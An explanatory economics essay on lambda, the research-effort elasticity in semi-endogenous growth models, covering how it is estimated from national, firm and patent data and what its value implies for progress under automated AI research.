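# Lambda, the elasticity of technological progress with respect to research effort: how it is estimated, and what it implies for an intelligence explosion

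## What lambda measures

Lambda is a parameter in economists' models of technological progress. It is an elasticity, the percentage by which the current pace of progress rises when research effort rises by 1 percent and the level of technology stays the same. If lambda is 0.4, 1 percent more research effort makes progress 0.4 percent faster. The parameter comes from growth theory, the branch of economics that explains why living standards rise over decades, and economists have since applied it to single technologies such as computer hardware, crops, medicines and software.

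AI forecasters care about lambda because automated research would multiply research effort far beyond anything in the historical record. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates that American research effort grew 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) estimates that if software matched the brain's ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world.

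### The law of motion for ideas

The model consists of a single equation, the law of motion for ideas:

g_A = theta × E^lambda × A^(-beta)

Here A is the level of technology and g_A is its growth rate. For a chess program, A might be how efficiently the program uses computing power. For a whole economy, it is usually total factor productivity (TFP), the output per unit of combined labour and capital. E is research effort, which economists measure as either the number of researchers or research spending divided by a wage. Theta is a constant that sets the units and the overall speed. The exponent lambda determines how strongly the pace of progress responds to effort, and the exponent beta determines how fast progress gets harder as technology advances.

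The equation derives from Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). In Romer's model, researchers produce designs for new goods, and the number of new designs per year is proportional to both the amount of research and the stock of existing designs. The stock matters because every researcher can use all of it at once. Romer reasoned that an engineer today gets more done than an equally educated engineer did a century ago because today's engineer can draw on a hundred more years of solved design problems. Dividing both sides of his equation by the stock gives a growth rate proportional to research effort alone, which is the law of motion with lambda equal to 1 and beta equal to 0.

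Romer acknowledged choosing both proportionalities largely for analytical convenience. He thought the proportionality to research effort was unimportant for the model's dynamics. He took the proportionality to existing knowledge more seriously because it allows growth to continue without bound, and he defended it on the ground that recent history gave no evidence of diminishing research opportunities.

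Romer's exponents imply that an economy with ten times the researchers should grow ten times as fast, indefinitely. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this "scale effect" is inconsistent with the record of the industrialised countries, and modified the model. In his version the number of new ideas per year is theta × E^lambda × A^phi, where neither exponent has to equal 1. Dividing by A gives the law of motion above, with beta equal to 1 minus phi. Many papers report phi instead of beta. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, American research effort rose 23-fold while the growth rate of TFP fell by a little under half. Romer's exponents imply that the growth rate should also have risen 23-fold.

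Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, explains phi with two images. If past discoveries make today's researchers more productive, they are standing on the shoulders of their predecessors and phi is positive. If the obvious ideas are found first, research resembles fishing in a pond with a fixed stock, where each catch makes the next one harder, and phi is negative. Percentage growth can become harder to sustain even when phi is positive. Suppose phi is 0.5. Each researcher then finds more ideas per year than a researcher did a generation ago, but the stock of ideas has grown faster still, so the same staff adds a smaller percentage to it. Beta is 0.5 in this case, and percentage growth slows unless the staff expands.

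### More effort now, harder ideas later

Suppose a laboratory improves some technology by 5 percent a year, with illustrative values of 0.4 for lambda and 0.8 for beta. If the laboratory doubles its staff overnight, its rate of improvement rises by a factor of 2^0.4, or 1.32, to 6.6 percent a year. Only lambda affects this immediate change, because the technology itself has not yet changed.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) solves the law of motion explicitly, showing that A^beta rises in proportion to E^lambda added up over time. Under this solution, if the laboratory keeps its larger staff for thirty years, it will multiply its technology by about 3.3, and its pace will drop to about 2.6 percent a year because it will have used up the easier improvements. Without the expansion, it would multiply its technology by about 2.7 and end up improving it by about 2.3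 percent a year. The extra staff makes its pace 32 percent faster on the first day but 12 percent faster after thirty years, partly because the enlarged laboratory has advanced further and faces harder problems.

If both versions of the laboratory ran for centuries, the one with twice the staff would lose its advantage in pace, but its technology level would settle at 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times the other's. The exponent, 0.5, is lambda divided by beta. This ratio, called r, measures the returns to research. It is the number of doublings of technology that each doubling of research effort eventually produces, in this case half a doubling.

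The same ratio governs a laboratory that never stops hiring. Economists call the state in which research effort and technology both grow at constant rates a balanced growth path. For g_A to stay constant, the push from growing effort has to cancel the drag from harder ideas exactly, which means that lambda times the growth rate of effort equals beta times the growth rate of technology. Rearranged:

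g_A = (lambda / beta) × g_E = r × g_E

If r is 0.5 and research staff grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 2 percent a year for as long as the staff keeps growing at that rate. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) treats this dependence of long-run growth on the growth of research effort as the essence of semi-endogenous growth theory. The theory is called "semi-endogenous" because research inside the model produces growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on things that modellers usually take as given, above all population growth.

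A laboratory with lambda at 0.2 and beta at 0.4 has the same r of 0.5, so it would also grow by 2 percent a year under the same hiring. But doubling its staff overnight would raise its pace by only 15 percent, compared with 32 percent for the laboratory in the example.

### How much faster progress goes

Multiplying research effort by some factor multiplies the pace of progress by that factor raised to the power lambda. The table gives the results for large increases.

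| Research effort | Pace if lambda = 0.2 | Pace if lambda = 0.4 | Pace if lambda = 0.6 | Pace if lambda = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 4.0 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 15.8 times | 100 times |
| 1,000 times | 4.0 times | 15.8 times | 63 times | 1,000 times |

The value of lambda makes little difference for small increases in research effort. Doubling effort multiplies the pace of progress by 1.15 if lambda is 0.2 and by 1.32 if it is 0.4, a difference that would be hard to detect in most data. With a thousandfold increase in effort, the pace is about four times faster at 0.4 than at 0.2. Making progress ten times faster takes about 46 times the effort if lambda is 0.6, about 316 times if it is 0.4, and 100,000 times if it is 0.2.

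The table shows the immediate effect of an increase in effort, before technology has advanced enough for beta to matter. It also assumes that lambda is constant over the whole range, which might not hold for the largest increases.

When lambda is below 1, a given number of person-years produces less progress if more people do the work in less time. Ten researchers working for ten years and a hundred working for one year both put in a hundred person-years. At a lambda of 1, both teams would make equal progress. At 0.4, the smaller team makes about four times as much progress, measured by the rise in A^beta, which grows in proportion to accumulated effort after adjusting for lambda. At 0.2, it makes more than six times as much.

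### Why lambda might lie below 1

The usual explanation for a lambda below 1 is duplication. Two firms race for the same patent, or two groups unknowingly run the same experiment, and the second result adds little or nothing to the stock of ideas. This happens more often when more people work in a field at once. Economists call it "stepping on toes", and often use the phrase for any source of diminishing returns among researchers working at the same time. But duplication does not necessarily put lambda below 1. Bloom and colleagues cite a model by Joseph Zeira in which lambda equals 1 despite patent races and duplicated work.

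Some research steps also have to be done in sequence. A plant breeder who needs the result of this season's cross before choosing the next one cannot compress ten seasons into one by hiring ten times the staff. Extra staff can run more crosses in parallel, but this helps less than a faster sequence would. Trammell and Korinek discuss the extreme case, in which the need for serial experiments caps the pace of progress no matter how many researchers there are.

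Coordination also takes time. Ten researchers form 45 pairs who might need to talk and twenty form 190, so as a team grows, it spends a larger share of its hours keeping everyone informed. Teams can avoid this by splitting up and talking less, but then they duplicate more work. A related burden belongs under beta. Inventors now first patent at a later age and work in larger teams than they used to, which the economist Benjamin Jones attributes to the growing amount a newcomer has to learn before reaching the frontier. That burden comes from the advance of knowledge and would affect even a field of constant size, whereas lambda covers only the losses from having many people work at the same time.

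Differences in talent can also lower lambda. If the ablest people enter research first, each expansion draws on less suited people, and doubling the headcount less than doubles the total ability. How much this lowers lambda depends on how effort is counted. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wage of college graduates, so a weaker researcher on a lower salary counts as less than one unit of effort. They give this as their main reason for setting lambda to 1 in their baseline. A plain headcount doesn't correct for talent, so the decline would show up as a lower lambda. The wage correction may also be incomplete. Erdil and colleagues cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that it can miss part of the gap between the average researcher and the marginal one.

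Bloom and colleagues argue that lambda might well be higher over the long run than over the short run. If a country tried to double its research within a year, duplication and the shortage of talent would greatly limit the gains, but over decades universities could train people and new fields could open up. Lambda could also exceed 1, a possibility Michael Kremer considered because researchers who can draw on a larger network of colleagues might each be more productive. Bloom and colleagues saw no consensus on the right value.

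### Copies of an AI system

Only some of these reasons apply to a workforce of AI systems. The one about talent largely does not, because a developer can run as many copies of its most capable model as its chips allow, and every copy is equally able. Trammell and Korinek give figures that suggest how much this might matter. Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the American economy imply an r of about one third, while Ekerdt and Wu, who adjust for the decline in average ability as research expanded, arrive at about three fifths.

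Automated researchers may also lose less effort to coordination. Trammell and Korinek observe that human brains are separate and communicate slowly, whereas a developer can use additional computing power to build a larger, better integrated system instead of more systems. They compare the human case to an economy in which everybody must live on a separate farmstead. Someone who measured the benefits of population growth there would underestimate what people achieve in laboratories and cities. By this analogy, lambda could be higher for automated research than any value economists estimate from human researchers. The strength of the analogy depends on how well very large systems divide up a research problem.

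Duplication is harder to predict. Copies can easily read one another's notes, which should reduce accidental repetition. But copies of one model share the same training and tendencies, so a thousand of them working on the same problem may come up with the same few approaches, while a thousand people with different educations would probably try a wider range.

Some research steps must still happen in sequence. Software that thinks faster can shorten the time between experiments, but a crop still takes a season to grow, and adding more copies of the software does not shorten a training run that takes three weeks on a computing cluster.

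The speed of the expansion is another reason to expect a lower lambda for AI systems. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that the computing capacity behind their 10 million virtual researchers has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that rate the virtual workforce would grow 23-fold in under four years, while American research effort took about seven decades to grow that much. Progress in software would add to this growth. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets research effort under full automation equal to computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the AI systems, so better software increases research effort, which in turn improves software. In the model, this loop produces runaway growth if r exceeds 1. Growth this fast leaves little time for the slow adjustments that might raise lambda over the long run, so the short-run value is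 probably more relevant.

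## Why national growth data reveal a ratio and not lambda itself

National statistics record research spending and productivity over many decades, but they contain almost no information about lambda because both series tend to rise steadily.

The growth-ratio estimate, the simplest way of getting a number out of such data, shows why. Taking logarithms of the law of motion and differentiating with respect to time removes the constant theta and leaves:

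growth rate of g_A = lambda × g_E − beta × g_A

The left-hand side is the rate at which progress is speeding up or slowing down. On a balanced growth path it is zero, so the equation reduces to the earlier result, r = g_A / g_E. If research effort grows by 5 percent a year and technology by 1.25 percent, r is 0.25. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough calculations.

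The calculation gives only the ratio of lambda to beta. With lambda at 0.2 and beta at 0.8, growing effort raises the pace of progress by 1 percent a year and harder ideas lower it by 1 percent. With lambda at 0.4 and beta at 1.6, each effect is 2 percent a year. Technology grows by 1.25 percent a year in both cases, and theta can absorb any difference in level. A longer record of the same steady growth would not distinguish the two pairs, because both would fit it perfectly.

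We can tell the pairs apart only if research effort departs from its trend. Suppose a country raises the growth of its research effort from 5 to 10 percent a year for a decade, ending with about 1.6 times the researchers it would otherwise have had. According to the law of motion, technology growth would rise from 1.25 to about 1.50 percent a year if lambda is 0.4, and to about 1.37 percent if it is 0.2. The two growth rates would differ by only about an eighth of a percentage point. American TFP growth varies far more than that, and the level of TFP was lower in 1983 than in 1976.

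### The estimate for the United States

Bloom and colleagues estimated the law of motion for the American economy as a whole as well as for narrower technologies such as computer chips and crops. They included the national figures because research on every existing product could run into diminishing returns while new products kept overall progress steady. Only aggregate data can show whether new fields make up for the slowdown in old ones.

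To measure research effort, they take each year's private and government investment in intellectual property from the national accounts and divide it by the graduate wage, for which they use the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Adjusting only for consumer prices would overstate the growth of effort, because researchers' pay has risen faster than prices.

They then compare research productivity at two dates. To calculate it, they raise research effort to the power lambda and divide TFP growth by the result. If lambda is 1, the 23-fold rise in effort since the 1930s and the slowdown in TFP growth together imply a roughly 40-fold fall in research productivity. Dividing the logarithm of this fall by the logarithm of the rise in TFP gives a beta of about 3.1.

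This calculation sets lambda to 1 as a normalisation, and nothing in the data supports 1 over 0.5 or 0.2. When lambda is 1, beta is the reciprocal of r, so a beta of 3.1 is equivalent to an r of 0.32, and doubling TFP eventually takes nearly nine times the research effort. Combining this beta with a lambda from another source leads to errors. For example, a beta of 3.1 and a lambda of 0.4 give an r of 0.13, about half of what the same data imply when beta is re-estimated with lambda at 0.4.

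Bloom and colleagues also checked how much their result depends on the data used. When they let the wage deflator grow 1 percentage point a year faster, which slows the measured growth of research effort by the same amount, beta falls from 3.1 to 2.5. Counting full-time-equivalent American researchers instead of using deflated spending changes the result little, and adding researchers in other rich countries produces a decline in research productivity at least as large. These checks test the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but they don't test lambda, which has to be chosen before beta can be calculated.

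### Why 67 years of data are worth about three observations

Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate both exponents at once from the same American series for 1948 to 2014. They added random shocks to the law of motion and searched for the values of lambda and beta that made the observed path of TFP most probable. The best fit was 1.33 for lambda and 5.42 for beta, with standard errors (the typical size of chance error in an estimate) of 0.82 and 2.51. A conventional 95 percent confidence interval for lambda therefore runs from about −0.3 to 2.9, which includes 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.

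The reason is collinearity, meaning that research effort and TFP move together too closely for their effects to be separated. Their correlation in these data is 0.974. To estimate lambda, an analyst would ideally compare years with the same level of technology but different research effort. The American data contain almost no such years because both series rose together. TFP alone predicts about 95 percent of the variation in research effort, which leaves only 5 percent for estimating the separate effect of effort.

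By Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb, the effective number of observations for separating two exponents is the actual number multiplied by 1 minus the squared correlation. Here that is 67 × (1 − 0.974²), or about 3. Even an ideal dataset needs at least four, because the law of motion has three unknowns (theta, lambda and beta) and the simplest noise term adds a fourth. At a correlation of 0.5, the same 67 years would count as about 50 observations.

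The ratio of the exponents, r, can be estimated much more precisely than either exponent. When the estimate of lambda is too high, the estimate of beta tends to be too high as well, so much of the error cancels in the ratio. Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 randomly re-created versions of the data (bootstrapping). Six of these runs gave a negative lambda, which would mean that extra research slows progress. Without those runs, the median r is 0.251 with a standard error of 0.056, or about 22 percent, compared with 62 percent for lambda and 46 percent for beta. With the six runs included, the standard error of r is 17.4, because r becomes enormous when the estimated denominator is close to zero.

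Erdil and colleagues also tested whether the data rule out a lambda of zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect on TFP. The p-value was 0.13, so if effort had no effect, chance would still produce evidence this strong for an effect about 13 percent of the time, which is too often to count as statistically significant. They conclude that the data provide only weak evidence that this measure of research influences this measure of technology. In their view, a reader who does not already accept a substantial lambda has little reason to trust the estimate of r or the finding that ideas are getting harder to find.

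This is a fair criticism of relying heavily on the American series, but it is poor evidence that lambda is zero. With a standard error of 0.82, a conventional test would detect a true lambda of 1 only about 23 percent of the time and a true lambda of 0.4 about 8 percent of the time, barely above the test's 5 percent false positive rate.

### When progress is slowing down

National data alone give r exactly only on a balanced growth path, and American TFP growth has fallen since the 1930s. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) object that most of the series in the original paper, including American TFP, do not show exponential growth at all.

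Suppose progress is slowing at a proportional rate d, so that g_A falls by a fraction d of itself each year. The left-hand side of the equation at the start of this section is then −d instead of zero, and rearranging gives:

r = g_A / (g_E + d / lambda)

This formula is derived here from the law of motion and is not a published estimator. When d is zero, it reduces to the growth ratio. When progress is slowing, the growth ratio overstates r, because part of the measured growth came from easier ideas that have since run out. The correction is larger when lambda is low. If growth in effort did less to sustain progress, a given slowdown implies a smaller beta, meaning a weaker drag from harder ideas. But beta falls proportionally less than lambda, so their ratio, r, also falls.

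American research effort rose 23-fold over seven decades, or about 4.5 percent a year. If TFP growth fell by 45 percent over the same period, d is about 0.85 percent a year. A beta of 3.1 at a lambda of 1 then implies that TFP grew by about 1.7 percent a year on average. The table applies the formula to these numbers. Its last column gives the rate at which TFP growth would settle if research effort kept growing by 4.5 percent a year.

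| Lambda assumed | Beta | r | Eventual TFP growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 0.32 | 1.4% |
| 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.29 | 1.3% |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.26 | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.9% |

The plain growth ratio for this period is 0.38, higher than every value of r in the table. Most of the uncertainty is still in beta, which triples from the bottom row to the top, while r rises by about two thirds. Even if lambda were zero, the slowdown alone would imply a beta of about 0.5. So the American record suggests that progress has become harder to sustain whatever lambda is, but how much harder depends heavily on lambda.

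The slowdown rate, d, is uncertain because it is estimated by comparing TFP growth in two decades at opposite ends of the record, and TFP growth varies a lot between decades for reasons unrelated to research. Dividing d by a small lambda magnifies any error in d. If the true slowdown were 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.85, r would rise only from 0.32 to 0.34 at a lambda of 1, but from 0.19 to 0.24 at a lambda of 0.2.

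The correction can be ignored only if the economy returns quickly to its balanced path, and the speed of that return also depends on lambda. If technology is growing 10 percent faster than its balanced rate, the drag from harder ideas exceeds the push from growing effort by 10 percent. The growth rate therefore shrinks each year by a fraction of about 0.1 × lambda × g_E, so the gap closes at a rate of roughly lambda × g_E. With research effort growing by 4.5 percent a year, half the gap disappears in about 15 years if lambda is 1, 39 years if it is 0.4, and 77 years if it is 0.2. At the lowest of these values, an economy that was off its path in 1948 would still have had more than half of the gap left in 2014.

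Using a different method, Erdil and colleagues reach a compatible result. They prove that the growth ratio becomes an exact estimate of r as lambda grows very large, provided that research effort keeps rising, and they warn that it can mislead when lambda is small. For the chess program Stockfish, the ratio is almost three times the r from their full model.

The formula also works when progress is speeding up. In that case, d is negative and the growth ratio is too low. If beta is positive, lambda must then exceed the rate of acceleration divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if progress accelerated by 1 percent a year while effort grew by 5 percent, lambda would have to be above 0.2. The American data show no sustained acceleration, so they don't provide such a lower bound.

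### Disputes over what counts as research effort

All of these calculations assume that the two series are accurate, but economists dispute both, beginning with the wage deflator. The average college graduate of 1949 came from a much smaller and more highly selected group than the average graduate of 2015. If the later graduates are less able relative to the researchers laboratories hire, graduate earnings understate the rise in the cost of a researcher, and the measured growth of effort is too high. In the postwar data, research effort grew by 5.15 percent a year and TFP by 1.41 percent, which gives a growth ratio of 0.27. If effort grew 1 percentage point more slowly, the ratio would be 0.34.

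Research equipment has the opposite effect. Laboratories buy computers and instruments as well as researchers' time, but dividing the whole budget by a wage treats all of it as spending on researchers. If computing becomes cheaper relative to wages, a dollar buys more research than the deflated series shows. As an illustration, if equipment makes up a fifth of research costs and its price falls by 10 percent a year relative to wages, effort would have grown about 2 percentage points a year faster than measured, and the postwar growth ratio would be about 0.20. A plain headcount leaves equipment out entirely. If equipment has grown along with the number of researchers, but faster, a statistical model that omits it will attribute its contribution to researchers and overstate their lambda.

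It is also unclear whose research belongs in the series. American firms use discoveries made in Germany and Japan, and progress in one industry often depends on research in another. Bloom and colleagues abandoned one promising case, the falling price of artificial light, because they could not construct a series that covered all the relevant research, which included work on generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. The problem matters most for young fields, where a narrow count of specialists starts near zero and can grow far faster than a broad count.

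Errors like these affect estimates of r and lambda differently. An error that shifts the long-run growth of effort changes the estimate of r directly. A temporary error barely changes the trend, and so barely changes r, but it distorts the small departures from trend that any estimate of lambda depends on. Erdil and colleagues give the example of using patents to measure research inputs. If a change in the law leads firms to file more patents for the same amount of research, measured effort jumps, technology does not respond, and the analyst infers a low lambda. Delays have a similar effect. If research takes twenty years to affect production, steady growth in effort still produces steady growth in technology, so the estimate of r is largely unaffected. But an analyst who compares this year's effort with this year's progress will miss the effect of any surge in effort.

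The pace of progress can also affect research effort. Firms may expand research when a field looks promising, which makes effort appear more effective than it is, or governments may spend more when progress stalls, which makes it appear less effective. The usual remedy is an instrument, an outside influence that changes research effort but has no other connection to the pace of progress. Good instruments are hard to find, and they tend to make estimates noisier, which would be a problem for a series whose estimate already has a standard error of 0.82.

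### Disputes over what counts as technology

Economists do not observe TFP directly, and their estimates depend on how they measure output, labour, capital and education. Erdil and colleagues cite an especially large disagreement over China, where one set of estimates puts TFP growth at 3.6 percent a year from 1978 to 2004 and another puts it near zero. American statistics are less contentious but depend on similar choices. Some of the rise in TFP may also come from moving workers and capital to better uses, without any new technology. If this reallocation explained a quarter of American TFP growth after 1948, excluding it would lower the growth ratio from 0.27 to 0.21.

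Guzey and colleagues go further and argue that economists should never use TFP as a measure of innovation. They also object to how Bloom and colleagues count ideas in their case studies. Between 1971 and 2014, the yearly increase in the number of transistors on a chip grew more than a millionfold, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold. Research productivity rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage. Bloom and colleagues used percentages for chips, but for medicine they counted years of life saved, because life expectancy has tended to rise in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues calculate that if life expectancy instead rises with the logarithm of the number of ideas, medical researchers became slightly more productive between 1975 and 2006.

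Bloom and colleagues concede part of this. They call their definition of an idea a convenience and suggest that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. For chips, the disagreement is largely about wording. A law of motion with a small positive beta implies that each researcher adds ever more transistors but an ever smaller percentage of the existing number, so research productivity rises by the first measure and falls by the second. The choice of definition matters more in medicine, where it changes which quantity goes into the law of motion as A.

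The scale used to measure technology affects beta and r but not lambda, because lambda is defined at a fixed level of technology. If 1 percent more effort makes life expectancy improve 0.4 percent faster, it also makes the logarithm of life expectancy, or any other steadily rising function of it, improve 0.4 percent faster at that same level. The inconsistent units that Guzey and colleagues object to therefore do not, in principle, prevent lambda from being measured. They are still an obstacle whenever the data consist of two trends, because the analyst then has to separate lambda from beta, which depends on the units.

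### Reasons to think lambda is above zero

Erdil and colleagues accept that there may be good reasons, outside the American series, to believe that research effort drives progress. The simplest is that new technologies come from people who work on them. If lambda were zero at every scale, a single researcher would advance American technology as quickly as a million do, which hardly anyone believes. But this argument only rules out a lambda of zero across the whole range. Lambda could still be 0.1 at the current scale, where the question is how much another 10 percent of research effort would add.

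Firms' willingness to pay for research is weaker evidence of a high lambda than it seems, because competition can support heavy spending even when lambda is low. A company may profit from a larger laboratory because it patents an invention a month before its rival, even if the country would have had the invention at almost the same date. Stronger evidence comes from data in which research effort and technology do not rise in lockstep. Erdil and colleagues find a statistically significant effect of research effort in the chess data, although they caution that reverse causation could account for some of it.

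The 67-year American series adds little to such outside evidence about lambda. If the errors in the estimate of 1.33 are roughly normal, the data are about 1.4 times as probable under a lambda of 0.4 as under a lambda of 0.2. Someone who initially thought the two values equally likely would, after seeing the data, put the odds at about 58 to 42 in favor of 0.4.

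## Estimates from patents and research spending, which average about 0.2

Economists can estimate lambda by comparing firms or countries that change their research budgets by different amounts in the same year. If a company expands its laboratory and then files more patents than a rival that does not, the difference gives some information about lambda. These comparisons make it easier to separate the effect of research effort from the effect of ideas becoming harder to find, which is very hard to do with national growth data. Economists have made them since at least the 1980s. Most of their estimates are below 0.5, and the average in one meta-analysis is about 0.2.

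### The patent equation

These studies start from Jones's version of the law of motion, in which the number of new ideas per year is theta × E^lambda × A^phi, and they count patents as ideas. Taking logarithms gives an equation that a standard regression can estimate:

log(new patents) = constant + lambda × log(E) + phi × log(A) + error

E is research spending or the number of researchers, and A, the stock of knowledge, is often the number of patents a country has accumulated. The coefficient on log(E) measures how strongly patents respond to research.

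Studies of firms often leave A out, since every firm can read the same published patents. A separate constant for each year can account for the growth of public knowledge, and one for each firm can account for lasting differences, such as a habit of patenting every invention. The estimate then depends on whether a firm patents more in the years when it does more research than usual.

The coefficient equals lambda only if patents rise in proportion to ideas. If 1 percent more ideas leads to only 0.8 percent more patents, perhaps because large laboratories keep more of their results secret, a lambda of 0.25 will be estimated as 0.2. Counting patents also gives a minor improvement the same weight as a new class of drug, so a laboratory that uses its extra staff mainly for minor improvements will seem to get more from those staff than it does. *Semi-endogenous Versus Schumpeterian Growth Models*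 (Herzer, 2022) reviews studies that test rival growth theories and lists the use of patents to measure knowledge as one of their limitations.

The measure of research also has to cover every input, including capital such as instruments and computers. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) gives researchers and capital separate exponents. Lambda is the sum of the two, but a regression that holds capital fixed estimates only the researchers' exponent. The difference is modest for ordinary research, because capital makes up only a small part of the cost: Besiroglu and colleagues put its share at 3 to 20 percent in most American science and engineering fields. If cost shares are proportional to the exponents, a researcher exponent of 0.2 corresponds to a lambda of 0.21 to 0.25.

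### What individual studies found

Besiroglu and colleagues collected eleven sets of estimates from seven earlier studies. Pakes and Griliches, and later Hall, Griliches and Hausman, compared American firms. Kortum estimated patent equations for the United States in a 1992 thesis on industry growth and a 1993 article. Porter and Stern compared members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Gong, Greiner and Semmler fitted a modified version of Romer's model to the United States and Germany. Abdih and Joutz used cointegration, a method for finding stable long-run relationships between series that trend over time.

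| Study | Version of the equation | Coefficient on research | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakes and Griliches | Adds up effects over several years | 0.56 | – |
| Hall, Griliches and Hausman | Basic patent equation | 0.16 to 0.34 | – |
| Hall, Griliches and Hausman | Separate constant for each firm | 0.23 to 0.32 | – |
| Hall, Griliches and Hausman | Each year's research depends on the last | 0.26 to 0.33 | – |
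| Kortum (1992) | Patent equation | 0.13 to 0.20 | – |
| Kortum (1993) | Patent equation | 0.12 to 0.30 | – |
| Porter and Stern | Direct estimate | 0.39 to 0.48 | 0.84 to 1.19 |
| Porter and Stern | International spillovers | 0.30 to 0.85 | 0.02 to 0.90 |
| Porter and Stern | Regional, language and trade spillovers | 0.20 to 0.36 | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| Gong, Greiner and Semmler | Modified Romer model | 0.10 to 0.48 | 0.10 to 0.83 |
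| Abdih and Joutz | Cointegration | 0.21 | 1.44 |

The firm results from Hall, Griliches and Hausman are fairly stable. Giving each firm its own constant narrows the range of estimates but leaves it centred between 0.25 and 0.3, so lasting differences in how readily firms patent probably do not explain the result. Porter and Stern's country-level coefficient is much less stable, ranging from 0.20 to 0.85 depending on which spillovers from other countries they allow for and how.

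Abdih and Joutz estimate a lambda of 0.21, close to the meta-analytic average, but they also estimate a phi of 1.44. Beta is then −0.44, so each advance makes the next percentage gain easier. With a constant research staff, the stock of knowledge would grow ever faster and reach infinity in finite time. That is hard to believe, and because long national series have the collinearity problem described earlier, it casts some doubt on the lambda from the same equation.

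Taking the midpoint of each range and averaging within and then across the seven studies gives about 0.31, with a median of 0.27. Besiroglu and colleagues use 0.4 for the exponent on researchers to illustrate their growth model, and describe it as consistent with this survey. That is on the high side, since seven of the eleven ranges lie entirely below 0.4, three include it and one estimate is above it.

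Some estimates fall outside the table. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) reports that Klüppel and Knott, who built a direct measure of research productivity, found a lambda of −0.1. Duplication alone cannot make lambda negative, because a duplicated experiment adds no knowledge but doesn't remove any either. It seems more likely that the true value is near zero, or that there is a problem with the data or the equation.

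### The meta-analysis behind the figure of 0.2

*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves (2020), combines many published estimates of the coefficient on research input and examines why they differ. The average is around 0.2, which they interpret as a strong stepping-on-toes effect. Much of the research they cite compares countries or regions, including OECD members, East Asian economies and Spanish regions, so their average is not simply a summary of the firm studies in the table.

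Averages like this usually give more weight to estimates with smaller standard errors. That reduces the influence of chance, but a large study with a flawed measure of research can have a small standard error and still be wrong. The average also combines estimates of somewhat different quantities, since doubling Spain's research budget may not have the same effect as doubling the world's.

Sequeira and Neves find higher estimates in studies that measure research by labour, use instrumental variables, include international linkages or use population to represent the stock of knowledge. They find lower estimates in studies that use population to represent research input or include only rich countries.

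The result for labour is consistent with extra spending partly raising pay. If a country increases its research budget by 10 percent and scientists' salaries rise by 4 percent as a result, only about 6 percent more research takes place. An analyst who measures research effort by spending would then estimate a lambda of 0.2 when the true value is 0.33. Counting researchers avoids this error.

Using population as the input also lowers the estimates, because population is a noisy measure of research effort, and noise in an input pulls its coefficient towards zero. Most people are not researchers, and a country can double its laboratories without any change in its population.

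Rich countries may give lower estimates because their research budgets move together more closely, which leaves less variation for estimating lambda. Their lambda may also be lower, since their laboratories work on many of the same problems at the frontier. The meta-analysis does not show which explanation is right.

### Why 0.2 may be too low

Measurement error could produce an estimate of 0.2 even if the true lambda is 0.4. The patent equation holds the stock of knowledge constant, so it can use only the variation in research effort that the stock does not predict. Suppose the stock predicts 90 percent of the variation in true effort, and reporting errors add random noise equal to 10 percent of that variation. Half of the remaining variation in measured effort is then noise, which cuts the estimate in half even though the research data are fairly accurate.

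Instrumental variables, the usual remedy for reverse causation, also correct for this noise if the instrument is unrelated to the reporting errors. Measurement error could therefore explain why the instrumented estimates in the meta-analysis are higher, but so could reverse causation, if governments fund more research when progress is slow.

Another problem is that the patent stock consists of past patents, so anything that persistently raises a country's patent count also raises its stock. If two countries have equally many researchers but the second grants twice as many patents per idea, the second will have twice the new patents and, in time, twice the accumulated patents. A regression across the two countries would attribute the whole difference in new patents to the stock, pushing the estimate of phi towards 1 and leaving little to attribute to research. Including a separate constant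 for each country removes the effect of permanent differences in patenting rules, but not of gradual changes in them.

If this happens often, studies that do not use the patent stock should find a larger effect of research. Consistent with this, Sequeira and Neves report higher estimates when studies use population instead, although population is such a crude measure of knowledge that it could introduce its own errors.

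Delays between spending and patents can also lower the estimates when a study compares the two in the same year. If a research project yields patents evenly over four years, a one-year burst of spending has only a quarter of its effect in the first year. A same-year comparison usually misses less than the remaining three quarters, because firms rarely change their research budgets for a single year. Even so, the highest estimate among the American firm studies, Pakes and Griliches's 0.56, comes from a model that adds up the effects of several years.

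Research can also produce ideas in places the regression leaves out. A German discovery may lead to a French patent, which a study of German patents would not count. *Spatial Knowledge Spillovers in Europe*, a separate meta-analysis, finds that a region with 1 percent more research spending has 0.482 percent more patents on average, and that spillovers from other regions raise patenting further. That is more than twice the 0.2 in Sequeira and Neves's meta-analysis. Part of the gap may be because inventive regions attract research money.

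Spillovers may also explain why estimates are higher in studies that include international linkages. Small countries do little research but benefit from a lot of foreign research, so they can patent more than their own research would suggest. A regression that omits foreign research therefore understates the effect of domestic research.

### Why 0.2 may be too high

Journals may publish large, statistically significant effects more readily than small or uncertain ones. This publication bias can inflate the average published estimate. If lambda were 0.1 and every study had a standard error of 0.1, only about one study in six would find a significant positive effect. If journals published only those studies, the average published estimate would be about 0.25.

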